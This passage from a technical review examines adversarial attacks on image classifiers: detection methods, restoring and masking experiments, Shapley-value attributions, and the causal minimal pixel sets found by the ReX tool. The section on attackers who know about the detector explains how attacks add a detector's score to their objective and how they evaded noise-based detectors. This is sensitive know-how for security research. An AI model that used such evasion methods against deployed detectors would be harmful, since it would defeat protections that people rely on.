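Clean images also lie near a decision boundary in certain directions. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) found an average distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for clean ones, so the clean images were slightly closer. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and found that the boundary stayed close along as many as 50 perpendicular directions, and usually between those directions too.

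The effect of masking depends on how the image responds to ordinary disturbances, because masking doesn't push in those carefully chosen directions. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measure this response in *Persistent Classification* by adding random noise. An image's persistence is the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies keep their label. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial images had much lower persistence than clean ones.

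Both findings can be true because decision boundaries curve. If an image of 784 pixels lies 0.37 from a flat boundary, random noise mostly moves it parallel to the boundary, and the noise can reach a standard deviation of about 0.7 per pixel before 30% of the noisy copies cross. If the image instead lies at the centre of a ball with a radius of 0.37, every direction leads out, and noise of about 0.013 per pixel is enough for 30% to cross. The distance to the nearest boundary is the same in both cases, but the tolerance for noise differs by a factor of more than 50. Bell and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial images lie in narrow or sharply curved regions of the wrong class, a less extreme version of the ball. Yang, Chen and colleagues had guessed something similar, describing an unstable region of the decision surface.

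A subtler form of the confound remains, although the crude form is wrong. If an adversarial image is unstable in most directions, masking almost any pixels will change its label, so we learn nothing specific about the masked pixels from the change. A convincing experiment would compare clean and adversarial images with the same logit margin, mask the same number of random pixels in each, and test whether masking the chosen pixels has a larger effect than masking the random ones. It would also report changes in the logits, since the label depends only on whether the margin crossed zero. None of the masking studies covered here did all of this.

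### Attackers who know about the detector

All the detection rates so far come from attacks that made no attempt to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score $D$ to the quantity that the attack minimises,

$$L_{\text{attack}}(x') + \lambda D(x'),$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong label and $\lambda$ sets the importance of staying hidden. Detectors have a poor record against this. Fidel and colleagues concede that attackers are ahead, and cite work by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. They left such a test of their own detector for later, remarking that Shapley values are awkward to differentiate. This is a weak protection if the values for logits reduce to weights times activations, which are easy to differentiate.

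Jha and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool the classifier and its attributions at the same time. They also cite evidence that small perturbations can rearrange attributions without changing the label, so each is possible separately. They tested only standard attacks. The main obstacle to attacking leave-one-out maps is computation, because each step of the attack would need thousands of classifier runs, although an attacker could estimate the spread from a random sample of pixels.

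Attackers tend to adapt to new detectors, as they did with noise-based detection. *The Odds are Odd* detected adversarial images by their tendency to drift back towards their true class when noise is added. Bell and colleagues describe how later attackers evaded this test by making images that drift towards an unrelated class instead. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) combined a noise test with a second test, which counts the steps an attack needs to move the image into another class. Clean images need few steps, but an adversarial image that resists random noise has to sit further inside the wrong class, so it needs unusually many. This combination caught attackers who optimised against the noise test, but those who optimise against both tests at once are harder to detect.

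### Newer networks and attacks

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use a mechanism called attention to set how much information each patch takes from the others. In *ViTGuard*, Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) consider ML-LOO impractical for these models. A typical input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so one map would take more than 150,000 runs.

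Sun and colleagues' own detector masks patches at random and has a second network fill them in from the visible ones. It then compares the classifier's attention and its internal summary of the image before and after, and flags the image if they differ too much. Over nine attacks, including adversarial patches, the AUC was close to 1, and the detector needed no adversarial images for training. They also report that it withstood an attack they designed to evade it, but defenders often find weaker attacks than outsiders do. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that attention falls on different regions in adversarial images, and reached an AUC above 0.95 on six attacks. *CausAdv* (2024) again describes detection in causal terms, but it removes filters inside the network instead of masking pixels.

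These detection scores can't confirm that a map shows the pixels that caused the misclassification, because a perturbation can leave a recognisable trace in an image whether or not that trace changed the label. *FeatureLens* (2025), for example, detects adversarial images with high accuracy from 51 statistics of the image, such as its frequencies, edges and textures, without using any information from inside the classifier.

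### Has anyone mapped the ACE of pixels in attacked images?

Apparently, no later work has masked pixels in attacked images to measure their average causal effect. Several later works use similar terms with other meanings. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* scores selected sets of pixels, and only in clean images. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) defines an "average causal effect" as a signed distance between the outputs of a group of layers before and after a change to the input.

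The most closely related paper is *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (2024), which studies low-level vision models, not classifiers. Its method replaces an 8 by 8 patch with patches from many natural photographs and averages the change in the output. Unlike the ACE, this average is taken over the replacement patches while the rest of the image stays fixed. The method could also be applied to a classifier under attack, and it would avoid the objection that an average over other images hides what happened in the attacked one.

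The amount of computation can't be the whole reason for the gap. A difference map for an attacked MNIST digit needs an interventional expectation for each of 784 pixels at two values, the clean one and the attacked one. With 1,000 images per expectation, that takes about 1.6 million runs of a small network.

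## Experiments that restore or permit the perturbation region by region

Masking a region of an adversarial image removes both the perturbation and the image content there. Label changes in masking experiments therefore don't show which part of the perturbation caused the error, and this limit applies to the occlusion tests in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025). An experimenter who has the clean image can remove only the perturbation by restoring the original pixel values.

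### What restoring measures

Let $x'_{R \to x}$ be the adversarial image with region $R$ restored to its clean values, and $x'_{R \to 0}$ the same image with $R$ blacked out. For any logit or difference of logits $Z$,

$$Z(x') - Z(x'_{R \to 0}) = \big[Z(x') - Z(x'_{R \to x})\big] + \big[Z(x'_{R \to x}) - Z(x'_{R \to 0})\big].$$

A masking experiment measures the left side. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the perturbation in $R$, and the second is the effect of blacking out the original image there. Masking gives only their sum, and most of it can come from the second term.

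Restoring also needs no invented fill value. If the attack changed each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, every partly restored image is also within $\epsilon$ of the clean one, and all of these images look the same to a person.

The result is an individual effect, measured while the other pixels keep their attacked values. Take the output $x_1 x_2$ again, with an attack that moves the image from $(0.8, 0.8)$ to $(0.9, 0.9)$. Restoring either pixel lowers the output from 0.81 to 0.72, an effect of 0.09. The pixel's ACE changed by only 0.05, because the ACE averages over images in which the other pixel was darker.

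These experiments require the clean image, which researchers have when they make their own attacks but not when they come across a suspicious image. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) tries to estimate the perturbation from the adversarial image alone, and warns that even a small reconstruction error might be too large, because attackers craft perturbations so finely. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), defences that "purify" an image before classifying it mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation and rarely reverse it, so when purification recovers the correct label, the recovery can't be credited to the return of clean values.

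### Suppression and promotion

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, restored ImageNet photographs one region of 13 by 13 pixels at a time. Their attacks were targeted, so they recorded two logits, one for the true label $y$ and one for the attacker's label $t$:

$$d_y = Z_y(x'_{R \to x}) - Z_y(x'), \qquad d_t = Z_t(x') - Z_t(x'_{R \to x}).$$

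A large $d_y$ means that the perturbation in $R$ had been lowering the true label's score, and a large $d_t$ means that it had been raising the wrong label's score. Their sum is the region's effect on the gap between the two scores. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels divides exactly into 529 such regions, so mapping it without overlap takes 530 runs of the network. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes similar comparisons inside networks by restoring one internal component at a time.

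A region is suppressing if $r = \log_2(d_t / d_y)$ is below −1, promoting if it is above 1, and balanced in between. For example, if restoring a region raises the true label's logit by $d_y = 0.2$ and lowers the wrong label's by $d_t = 0.5$, then $r = \log_2 2.5 \approx 1.3$ and the region is promoting.

Xu and colleagues replace negative values of $d_y$ and $d_t$ with a small positive constant to keep the ratio defined. As a side effect, if a region's perturbation worked against the attack on both counts, both values become that constant, so $r = 0$ and the region counts as balanced. They draw only the top 70% of regions by total effect, which probably leaves most such regions out of the pictures.

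In an attack that changed the prediction for a photograph from "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", the suppressing regions lay on the dog's face. When the target for the same photograph was "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the suppressing regions stayed in place and the promoting ones moved. In an attack from "badger" to "computer", most regions were promoting. In an attack from "catamaran" to "container ship", the image areas that mattered for the two labels overlapped, and the regions there were mostly balanced. Xu and colleagues don't report how many regions of each type they found across all their images, so it is hard to tell how typical these examples are.

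### Do the effects match the activation maps?

For 5,000 adversarial images, Xu and colleagues report the correlation, across regions, between the total restoring effect and the size of the perturbation in the region. They also report an overlap score based on class activation maps. The score is the $L_2$ size of the perturbation within the 30% of pixels where the map is highest, divided by its $L_2$ size over the whole image.

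The experiments used four attacks: an iterative gradient-sign attack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, an elastic-net attack that favours sparse changes, and a structured attack that favours changes in groups of neighbouring pixels. Each cell gives the value for a 101-layer ResNet first, then the value for Inception.

| Attack | Correlation of effect with size | Overlap with true label's map (clean image) | Overlap with target label's map (adversarial image) |
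|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.522, 0.248 | 0.594, 0.634 | 0.604, 0.655 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.609, 0.620 | 0.610, 0.654 | 0.823, 0.784 |
| Elastic net | 0.710, 0.697 | 0.625, 0.630 | 0.880, 0.865 |
| Structured | 0.783, 0.702 | 0.626, 0.767 | 0.941, 0.983 |

They infer from the low correlations in the top row that the gradient-sign attack is far from optimal, since a good attack would change the most sensitive pixels most. That may be true, but the attack also changes all pixels by similar amounts, and a quantity that hardly varies from region to region can't correlate strongly with much. Judging by the attack's average norms, its root-mean-square change is about 1.2 times its mean change, compared with about 2 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

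A perturbation spread evenly over the image would have an overlap score of $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. For the true label, seven of the eight scores lie between 0.594 and 0.654, so in those cases the 30% of pixels that matter most for the correct label contain only 35% to 43% of the squared perturbation. This weak match agrees better with the observation in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) that most attacks search the whole image without regard for where the object is.

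The scores for the target label are much higher, but the map comes from the adversarial image, and the perturbation helped to create it. If an attack adds faint frog-like texture in one corner, the "bullfrog" map will highlight that corner. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, show that such maps depend strongly on the attack. In their CIFAR-10 examples, changing a few pixels a lot moved the activation map towards those pixels or away from them, whereas projected gradient descent left the map for the predicted label in roughly the same place. So the high overlap shows that the evidence for the wrong label is where the attacker put it, but it doesn't show that one could have predicted that location from the clean image.

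### Attacks confined to part of the image

One can also forbid the attacker to change part of the image and run the attack again. This tests something different from removing part of a finished perturbation, because the attacker can compensate elsewhere in the image.

Xu and colleagues excluded the weakest regions, which together made up 30% of the summed restoring effects, and reran each attack on the rest. On the ResNet, Carlini and Wagner's original attack had altered 268,117 colour values, practically the whole image. The confined version altered 21,103 and still succeeded every time, though its $L_2$ size rose from 0.697 to 0.727. If the attack used all the pixels it was allowed, about 8% of the image accounted for 70% of the summed effects, a far higher concentration than in the linear classifier with 784 equal pixels. The confined gradient-sign attack altered 61,055 values, succeeded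 on 96.7% of images, and had to double its largest change from 0.017 to 0.035.

They also confined an attack to the area that mattered most for the true label. This was a poor choice for an image of a flatworm that was misclassified as a knot. The perturbation in the most heavily changed region reached a size of 1.2, compared with 0.25 for the unconfined attack, which had used areas outside the flatworm to promote "knot".

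*LP-BFGS attack* (2022) permits changes only to the colour values with the highest integrated gradients. However the pixels are chosen, an attack's success doesn't by itself show that the choice mattered, because the same number of random pixels might have worked as well. Testing this requires running the attack on random pixels too and comparing the results.

An attack can also succeed without concentrating large changes in a few places. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studied attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes, which normally produce concentrated changes. Capping the concentration left the attacks highly effective on 766 test images and brought the adversarial images closer to the clean ones on learned measures of visual similarity.

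Carlini and Wagner had earlier made sparse attacks by limiting which pixels could change. Their $L_0$ attack starts with every pixel allowed to change. It runs an $L_2$ attack, excludes the pixels that contributed little, and repeats these two steps until the $L_2$ attack fails. The older saliency map attack starts with an empty set and adds pixels to it.

### Two pixels that work only together

The results of restoring pixels are harder to interpret when the effects of different parts of a perturbation depend on each other. Suppose an attack changes two pixels, and the wrong label's lead over the correct one rises by 4 with both changes but stays the same with only one. Restoring either pixel in the adversarial image then removes the whole increase of 4, even though adding either change alone to the clean image has no effect.

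The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides such a joint effect among the contributors. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ perturbed pixels, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the pixels in $S$ have their attacked values and all others have their clean ones. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

To compute pixel $i$'s Shapley value, one applies the changes to the clean image one at a time, records how much the score moves when pixel $i$ is changed, and averages this over all orders. In the example, the score moves by 4 when the last pixel is changed, and each pixel is last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

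Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard argument for this rule, which is that only this rule has all four of these properties: the values add up to the total effect, pixels that always contribute equally get equal values, a pixel that acts independently of the others gets its own effect, and the values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the values for each score. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes the usual version for images, in which pixels outside $S$ take a fixed baseline value. Here those pixels take their clean values, so there is no need to choose a baseline.

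All three answers about the two pixels are correct. The 4 means that restoring this pixel, while leaving the rest of the attack in place, removes the attack's entire effect. The 0 means that changing this pixel alone has no effect on the score. The 2 is the pixel's fair share of the credit, but no single edit to the image changes the score by 2.

Comparing this case with two others shows what each number can miss. In every row the full attack raises the score by 4.

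| How the two changes combine | Restoring one | Adding one alone | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Each adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases. Someone who looked only at the restoring effects in the middle row would conclude that neither pixel mattered.

The last column uses a definition from Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They treat the two pixels as a single unit, compute its Shapley value, and subtract the value that each pixel has when the other is left clean. They also prove that the average over all pairs of units has a simple form:

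$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big].$$

The bracket, which is the effect of restoring unit $i$ minus the effect of adding it alone, equals the sum of that unit's interactions with all the others. Comparing the maps of these two effects therefore shows where a perturbation depends on regions acting together. For 256 regions, both maps together take only 514 runs. In the product $x_1 x_2$, restoring a unit gives 0.09 and adding it alone gives 0.08, so the interaction is 0.01.

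Xu and colleagues subtracted the perturbation from regions of the adversarial image because this accounts for how regions work together, which adding it to regions of the clean image does not. They are right about this, but subtracting counts a joint effect in full for every region involved, so the two effects in the top row of the table add up to 8, twice the effect of the whole attack.

### Interactions and attacks that transfer

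Wang, Ren and colleagues studied why some adversarial images also fool networks they weren't made for. They proved that multi-step attacks tend to produce larger interactions than single-step attacks, and found on ResNets and DenseNets that perturbations with larger interactions transfer less well. When they penalised interactions during the attack, transfer improved. The share of images made for DenseNet-201 that also fooled Inception-v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%.

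One interpretation is that interactions among pixels are specific to one network, while effects that add up transfer to others. If so, single-pixel maps will be most misleading for attacks fitted closely to one network over many steps. The comparison needs perturbations of equal size because interactions also grow with magnitude, so Wang, Ren and colleagues fixed the $L_2$ size.

*Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) examines interactions among the pixels of the adversarial image rather than among the changes made to them. In a ResNet-18, these interactions were strongly negative when at least 80% of the other pixels were present. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, they shifted only slightly and remained a mix of positive and negative. The effect of an attack on pixel interactions therefore seems to depend a good deal on the kind of network.

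### Which regions make an attack cheaper

Wang, Lin and colleagues combine the Shapley value with permission. They divide an image into an 8 by 8 grid and define $\text{cost}(S)$ as the size of the perturbation that an attack needs when it may change only the regions in $S$. A region's Shapley value is then its share in lowering the cost. Counting savings as positive,

$$\sum_R \phi_R = \text{cost}(\emptyset) - \text{cost}(\text{all regions}).$$

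An attack that isn't allowed to change any pixels can't succeed, so its cost is undefined. The workaround is to add a border that makes the image a sixth wider and taller, and to use the cost of attacking only the border as $\text{cost}(\emptyset)$.

One experiment compared an $L_2$ attack with an $L_\infty$ attack on three networks and four collections of photographs. The two attacks distribute their changes differently. In one portrait, the $L_\infty$ perturbation covered the image evenly, yet the regions with large shares were mostly on the face. The overlap between two maps was calculated by rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, then dividing the sum of the smaller values at each position by the sum of the larger ones. The shares for the two attacks overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76, depending on the network and data, while the perturbation sizes overlapped by 0.47 to 0.67.

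They conclude that both attacks rely on similar regions, which would mean that vulnerability depends more on the image and the network than on the attack. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each average covers only ten images and two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would already score 0.5. Maps with mostly high values would score even higher by chance. Shuffling the regions of one map would have given the right baseline. The direction is at least consistent, since the shares agreed better than the sizes in all twelve comparisons.

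### Groups of perturbed pixels

Their other measure looks for groups of pixels that cooperate. For a group $S$, Wang, Lin and colleagues define the interaction as

$$I[S] = \phi'_S - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,$$

where $\phi'_S$ is the Shapley value of the group treated as one player. The score is the target label's logit minus the true label's, with clean values wherever the perturbation is absent. They start from blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and repeatedly merge neighbours whose interaction is large in absolute value.

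This definition is almost the same as the one for pairs, but $\phi_i$ is now a pixel's value when all the others are in play, including its partners in the group. As a result, the formula gives $4 - (2 + 2) = 0$ for the two pixels that work only together. If three pixels raise the score by 6 only when all are present, each has a value of 2. Merging two of them leaves two players with 3 each, so the interaction of the merged pair is $3 - 4 = -1$. Wang, Lin and colleagues read a negative value as conflict, although these pixels cooperate perfectly. Using the absolute value in the merging step hides the sign problem, but a pair that cooperates only with each other would still score zero and be missed.

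To save time, the calculation splits each pixel's change into $K$ equal parts and estimates each part's contribution from a gradient, which is accurate when $K$ is large. But as $K$ grows, a pixel's value approaches its integrated gradient along the line from the clean to the adversarial image, so a group's value approaches the sum of its members' values. The measured interaction therefore shrinks towards zero regardless of how the pixels interact.

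The resulting groups did not follow visible objects. One group in a portrait, for example, covered the neck, some hair and other areas. So it seems safer to treat the groups as patches of neighbouring pixels than as units of cooperation. The patches are still useful for comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from attacked images with correct labels. The table gives the percentage of groups of each kind, for the ordinary network and then the adversarially trained one.

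| Network | In the foreground, birds | In the foreground, Pascal VOC | Mainly lower the true label, birds | Mainly lower the true label, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.8, 80.8 | 55.6, 90.4 | 62.8, 77.9 | 34.9, 55.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 69.0, 78.6 | 66.2, 85.7 | 44.0, 68.4 | 43.8, 63.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6, 84.9 | 60.8, 89.2 | 58.2, 82.8 | 31.6, 48.2 |

The columns on the true label come from a plain restoring test. Wang, Lin and colleagues restored a whole group and checked which of the two logits changed more. The result depends on their interaction formula only through the choice of groups, so it is more trustworthy than the groups themselves. (They compared absolute changes, so a group that happened to *raise* the true label's logit would be counted as lowering it.)

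In the ordinary networks trained on Pascal VOC, a dataset of images of everyday objects, most groups mainly promoted the wrong label, as most regions did in the attack on the badger. Adversarial training shifted the balance towards suppressing the correct label in all six comparisons. This is plausibly because an adversarially trained network no longer responds to slight evidence for another class, so the attacker has to weaken the evidence for the correct class, most of which is on the object.

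### How few pixels undo an attack

Prakash and colleagues replaced randomly chosen pixels with random neighbours. Changing about 0.1% of the image, or 90 of 89,401 pixels, recovered the correct label for a significant portion of adversarial images. Clean images kept their labels even when ten times as many pixels changed. The complete defence also removes noise from the whole image, so its overall success can't be attributed to those 90 pixels.

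A neighbour's value isn't the clean value, so this doesn't quite restore the image, but it suggests that one can undo some attacks almost anywhere in the image. This is because, as *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, a minimal perturbation leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that even a slight move back towards the clean image recovers the label. In the linear classifier with 784 pixels, recovery took 185 restored pixels only because the attack had gone well past the boundary. If the attack had stopped just beyond the boundary, restoring any single pixel would have been enough.

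The number of pixels needed to change the prediction therefore depends on how far the attacker pushed it. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) confirmed this for pixel deflection. When the attack accounted for the random replacements, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker could obtain a chosen label 97% of the time. A pixel count is weak evidence of responsibility unless it is reported with the share of the logit change those pixels account for.

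Attackers also restore pixels to make perturbations sparser. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attacks networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses. After finding an adversarial image, the method restores the perturbed pixels one by one, starting with those that seem to matter least, until the image is no longer adversarial. It classes the pixels restored before that point as redundant and the rest, including the one whose restoration ended the attack, as necessary. This division depends on the order of restoration. If either of two changes is enough for the attack, the one restored earlier counts as redundant and the other as necessary, even when their effects are identical.

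## Minimal sets of pixels and the choice of fill value

Whether a perturbed pixel counts as necessary or redundant need not depend on the order in which pixels are restored. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of what it means for one event to cause another on a particular occasion, and a group at King's College London has applied it to image classifiers. The group looks for a minimal set of pixels that preserves one prediction when the rest of the image is hidden. The method uses only one image, so the result can't be an average over images. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

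### The cause of one prediction

In this theory, a set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred, if it would not have occurred had those variables taken other values, and if no smaller part of the set has the same property. (The general definition also lets one hold some other variables fixed while making the change. For pixels this makes no difference, because they don't cause one another.)

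Chockler and colleagues give each pixel a switch. A pixel has its original value when its switch is on and a fill value when it is off. They start with every switch off and ask which ones someone must turn on to get the original label back. Write $L(x)$ for the label of image $x$, and $x_S$ for the image in which only the pixels in $S$ keep their original values. A minimal sufficient set $S$ satisfies

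$$L(x_S) = L(x), \qquad L(x_T) \neq L(x) \ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S.$$

Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" if pixel 1 is visible, or if pixels 2 and 3 are both visible, and "cat" otherwise. An image with all three pixels visible has two minimal sufficient sets for "dog", {1} and {2, 3}. The second is larger but still minimal, because neither of its pixels is enough alone. Someone who masks only one pixel at a time will conclude that none of them matters, because the label stays "dog" each time.

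In 2004, Chockler and Halpern quantified actual causation with the degree of responsibility. For a pixel, this is one divided by the size of the smallest cause that contains it. The value depends on whether one starts from the full image or the masked image. In the full image, the causes of "dog" are the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, since masking either pair leaves one pixel, which isn't enough for that prediction. Starting from the masked image gives the sufficient sets instead, and the same calculation then gives the pixel's sufficient responsibility.

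| Pixel | Effect on the label of masking it alone | Responsibility, from the full image | Sufficient responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The Shapley values sum to 1, which is the whole difference between "cat" and "dog". Responsibilities have no fixed sum, so they can't be treated as shares of an effect.

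### How ReX searches

Finding exact minimal sets is intractable. A set of 1,600 pixels has $2^{1600}$ subsets, and in the worst case one has to rule out nearly all of them. It would be enough to try removing each pixel in turn if showing more of an image could never destroy a label, but with real classifiers it can. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports a set of pixels that a ResNet50 labelled "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

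Chockler and colleagues therefore built a tool, ReX, that looks for approximately minimal sets. It needs only the classifier's labels and works as follows.

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier with each combination of them masked.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility according to which combinations keep the label.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label and cut its rectangles into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, hold one at its original values while refining the other, then swap them.
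4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility. Spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting cuts, add up the results and rank the pixels.
6. Start from a fully masked image and reveal pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

The last step guarantees that the set is sufficient, because it tests the set on the classifier. The set may not be minimal, though, because ReX never removes pixels that later turn out to be unnecessary. On a ResNet50, the whole search takes about six seconds per image.

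The description of step 2 doesn't quite match the definition of sufficient responsibility. Chockler and colleagues describe scoring a rectangle $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be masked before this rectangle becomes decisive. In the three-pixel example, this gives every pixel 1/2, which is its responsibility measured from the full image, not its sufficient responsibility. The error could make the ranking worse and the set larger, but it can't make the set insufficient.

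A more important assumption is that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. If a decisive pixel is surrounded by irrelevant ones, ReX may discard its rectangle early. Chockler and colleagues say this could happen "especially in the case of adversarial images". They report that they had not seen it in practice, but they did not test any adversarial images.

### How many pixels a label needs

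The table shows the average size of ReX's sets as a percentage of the image. ECSSD is a collection of visually complex photographs.

| Network | ImageNet | Pascal VOC | ECSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| ConvNext | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Vision transformer | 16.9 | 22.1 | 20.1 |

Chockler and colleagues summarise their minimal sets as covering 3% to 5% of the image, which is about right for the two convolutional networks but far too low for the transformer. As a check, they pasted patches onto photographs without changing the label and measured how much of each set avoided the patch. For ResNet50, 97% of the set avoided it, against 85% to 92% for other methods. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because pixels chosen at random would probably have scored about 90%. The patches must have been small, since one of the other methods scored 92% with sets covering two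 thirds of the image.

An image can also contain several sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues found four separate ones in a photograph of a starfish. When one set is masked, the others remain, and the classifier may well still assign the same label. A sufficient set may therefore be unnecessary, and an unchanged label after masking doesn't show that the masked pixels were irrelevant.

Keeping the label is also a weak requirement because the classifier's confidence can fall sharply. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph that ResNet50 labelled a wash basin with 60% confidence. The sufficient set kept that label with 4% confidence, which is enough to rank first when the remaining probability is spread over hundreds of other classes.

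They responded by dividing the image more finely. A *complete* set of pixels produces the original label on its own, and masking it in the full image changes the label. One can also require it to reach some fraction of the original confidence. The *adjustment* pixels are the additional ones needed to match the original confidence to four decimal places. For the wash basin, the complete set had a confidence of 76%, higher than the full image, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels lowered the confidence to 60%, although the classifier also labelled them a wash basin on their own.

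Across three networks and three collections of photographs, about 4% of the image was enough to produce the original label, but matching the original confidence took about 53%. The claim that a prediction "rests on" a few pixels can therefore be true of the label but not of the confidence. MobileNet needed many more pixels than ResNet50 to reach the label, but comparatively few adjustment pixels after that.

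### Different networks, right and wrong predictions

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The average minimal set ranged from 5% of the image for one ConvNext model to 25% for an Inception model. ResNets with 152 layers needed about 14%, four times as much as the ResNet50 in the other study, so the size of the minimal set isn't a stable property of a family of networks.

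The sets also lay in different places. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of the two sets. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best networks of each family. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the sets differ in size. If one covers 5% of the image and the other 22%, the coefficient can't exceed about 0.37, even if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. Still, most pairs were well below the maximum their sizes allowed.

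Wrong predictions had larger sets than right ones, by 2.6 percentage points of the image after allowing for differences between networks. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest comparing a new prediction's set with those of earlier right and wrong predictions as an extra check. Because the difference is so small, the check would probably miss most errors. The errors studied were also ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs, such as a grey fox labelled "hyena", so the data don't show whether an attack would make the sets larger or smaller.

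In one of their examples, a ConvNext and an EVA network relied on very similar pixels in a picture of a home theatre, but the first labelled it "television" and the second "home theater". The location of the pixels in each set doesn't explain the difference in label, which depends on what each network computes from them.

### Missed tumours

A sufficient set is of little use when the classifier predicts that something is absent. If a fully masked brain scan already gets the label "no tumour", the minimal set is empty. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what small change would change the label to "tumour".

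They first ran ReX on scans that the classifier had labelled positive and stored the resulting sets. For each negative scan, they found the most similar positive one, then gradually moved the pixel values inside a small rectangle of the negative scan towards those in the positive scan's set. If the label didn't flip, they tried a larger rectangle. Using complete sets, they flipped 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images while staying within a fixed distance of the original. Methods based on image generators also flipped labels, but they usually altered the image far more.

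In one scan where the classifier had missed a tumour, a small change was enough to produce the right answer. The success rates don't measure how well the method explains such misses, because they pool these scans with scans that the classifier correctly called negative. Flipping the label of a healthy brain exposes a weakness in the classifier, and the altered scan is then much like an adversarial image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not simulate disease. They did not examine images that someone else had attacked, and the other three papers on minimal sets report no tests on adversarial images.

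### The fill value

Each of these sets is sufficient only for a particular fill value. An image in which 96% of the pixels have the same colour is unlike anything in a normal training set, and Kelly, Chanchal and Blake concede that almost every image ReX creates is of this kind. They used a fill value of 0 after preprocessing, which isn't necessarily black. A very small set may therefore mean that the network needs little evidence, or that it happens to work well with blank surroundings.

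In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) varied the fill value on three convolutional networks, using zero and the lowest, highest and average pixel values. In one selected example, a photograph of an ibex, the classifier labelled every resulting set "ibex", although none of the sets contained any part of the animal. Across the experiments, sets found with different fills overlapped with Dice coefficients between 0.56 and 0.78, so a good part of each set depended on the fill.

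They also pasted each set of pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other things, and counted how often the classifier still gave the same label. No fill value was consistently best. For the RegNetY network, the highest and lowest values gave similar results on ImageNet, while zero gave the best results on Pascal VOC.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues had earlier tried to define what a good fill would be. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) breaks a network's output into contributions from groups of inputs that act together. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the contribution of the group $S$ is

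$$U_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

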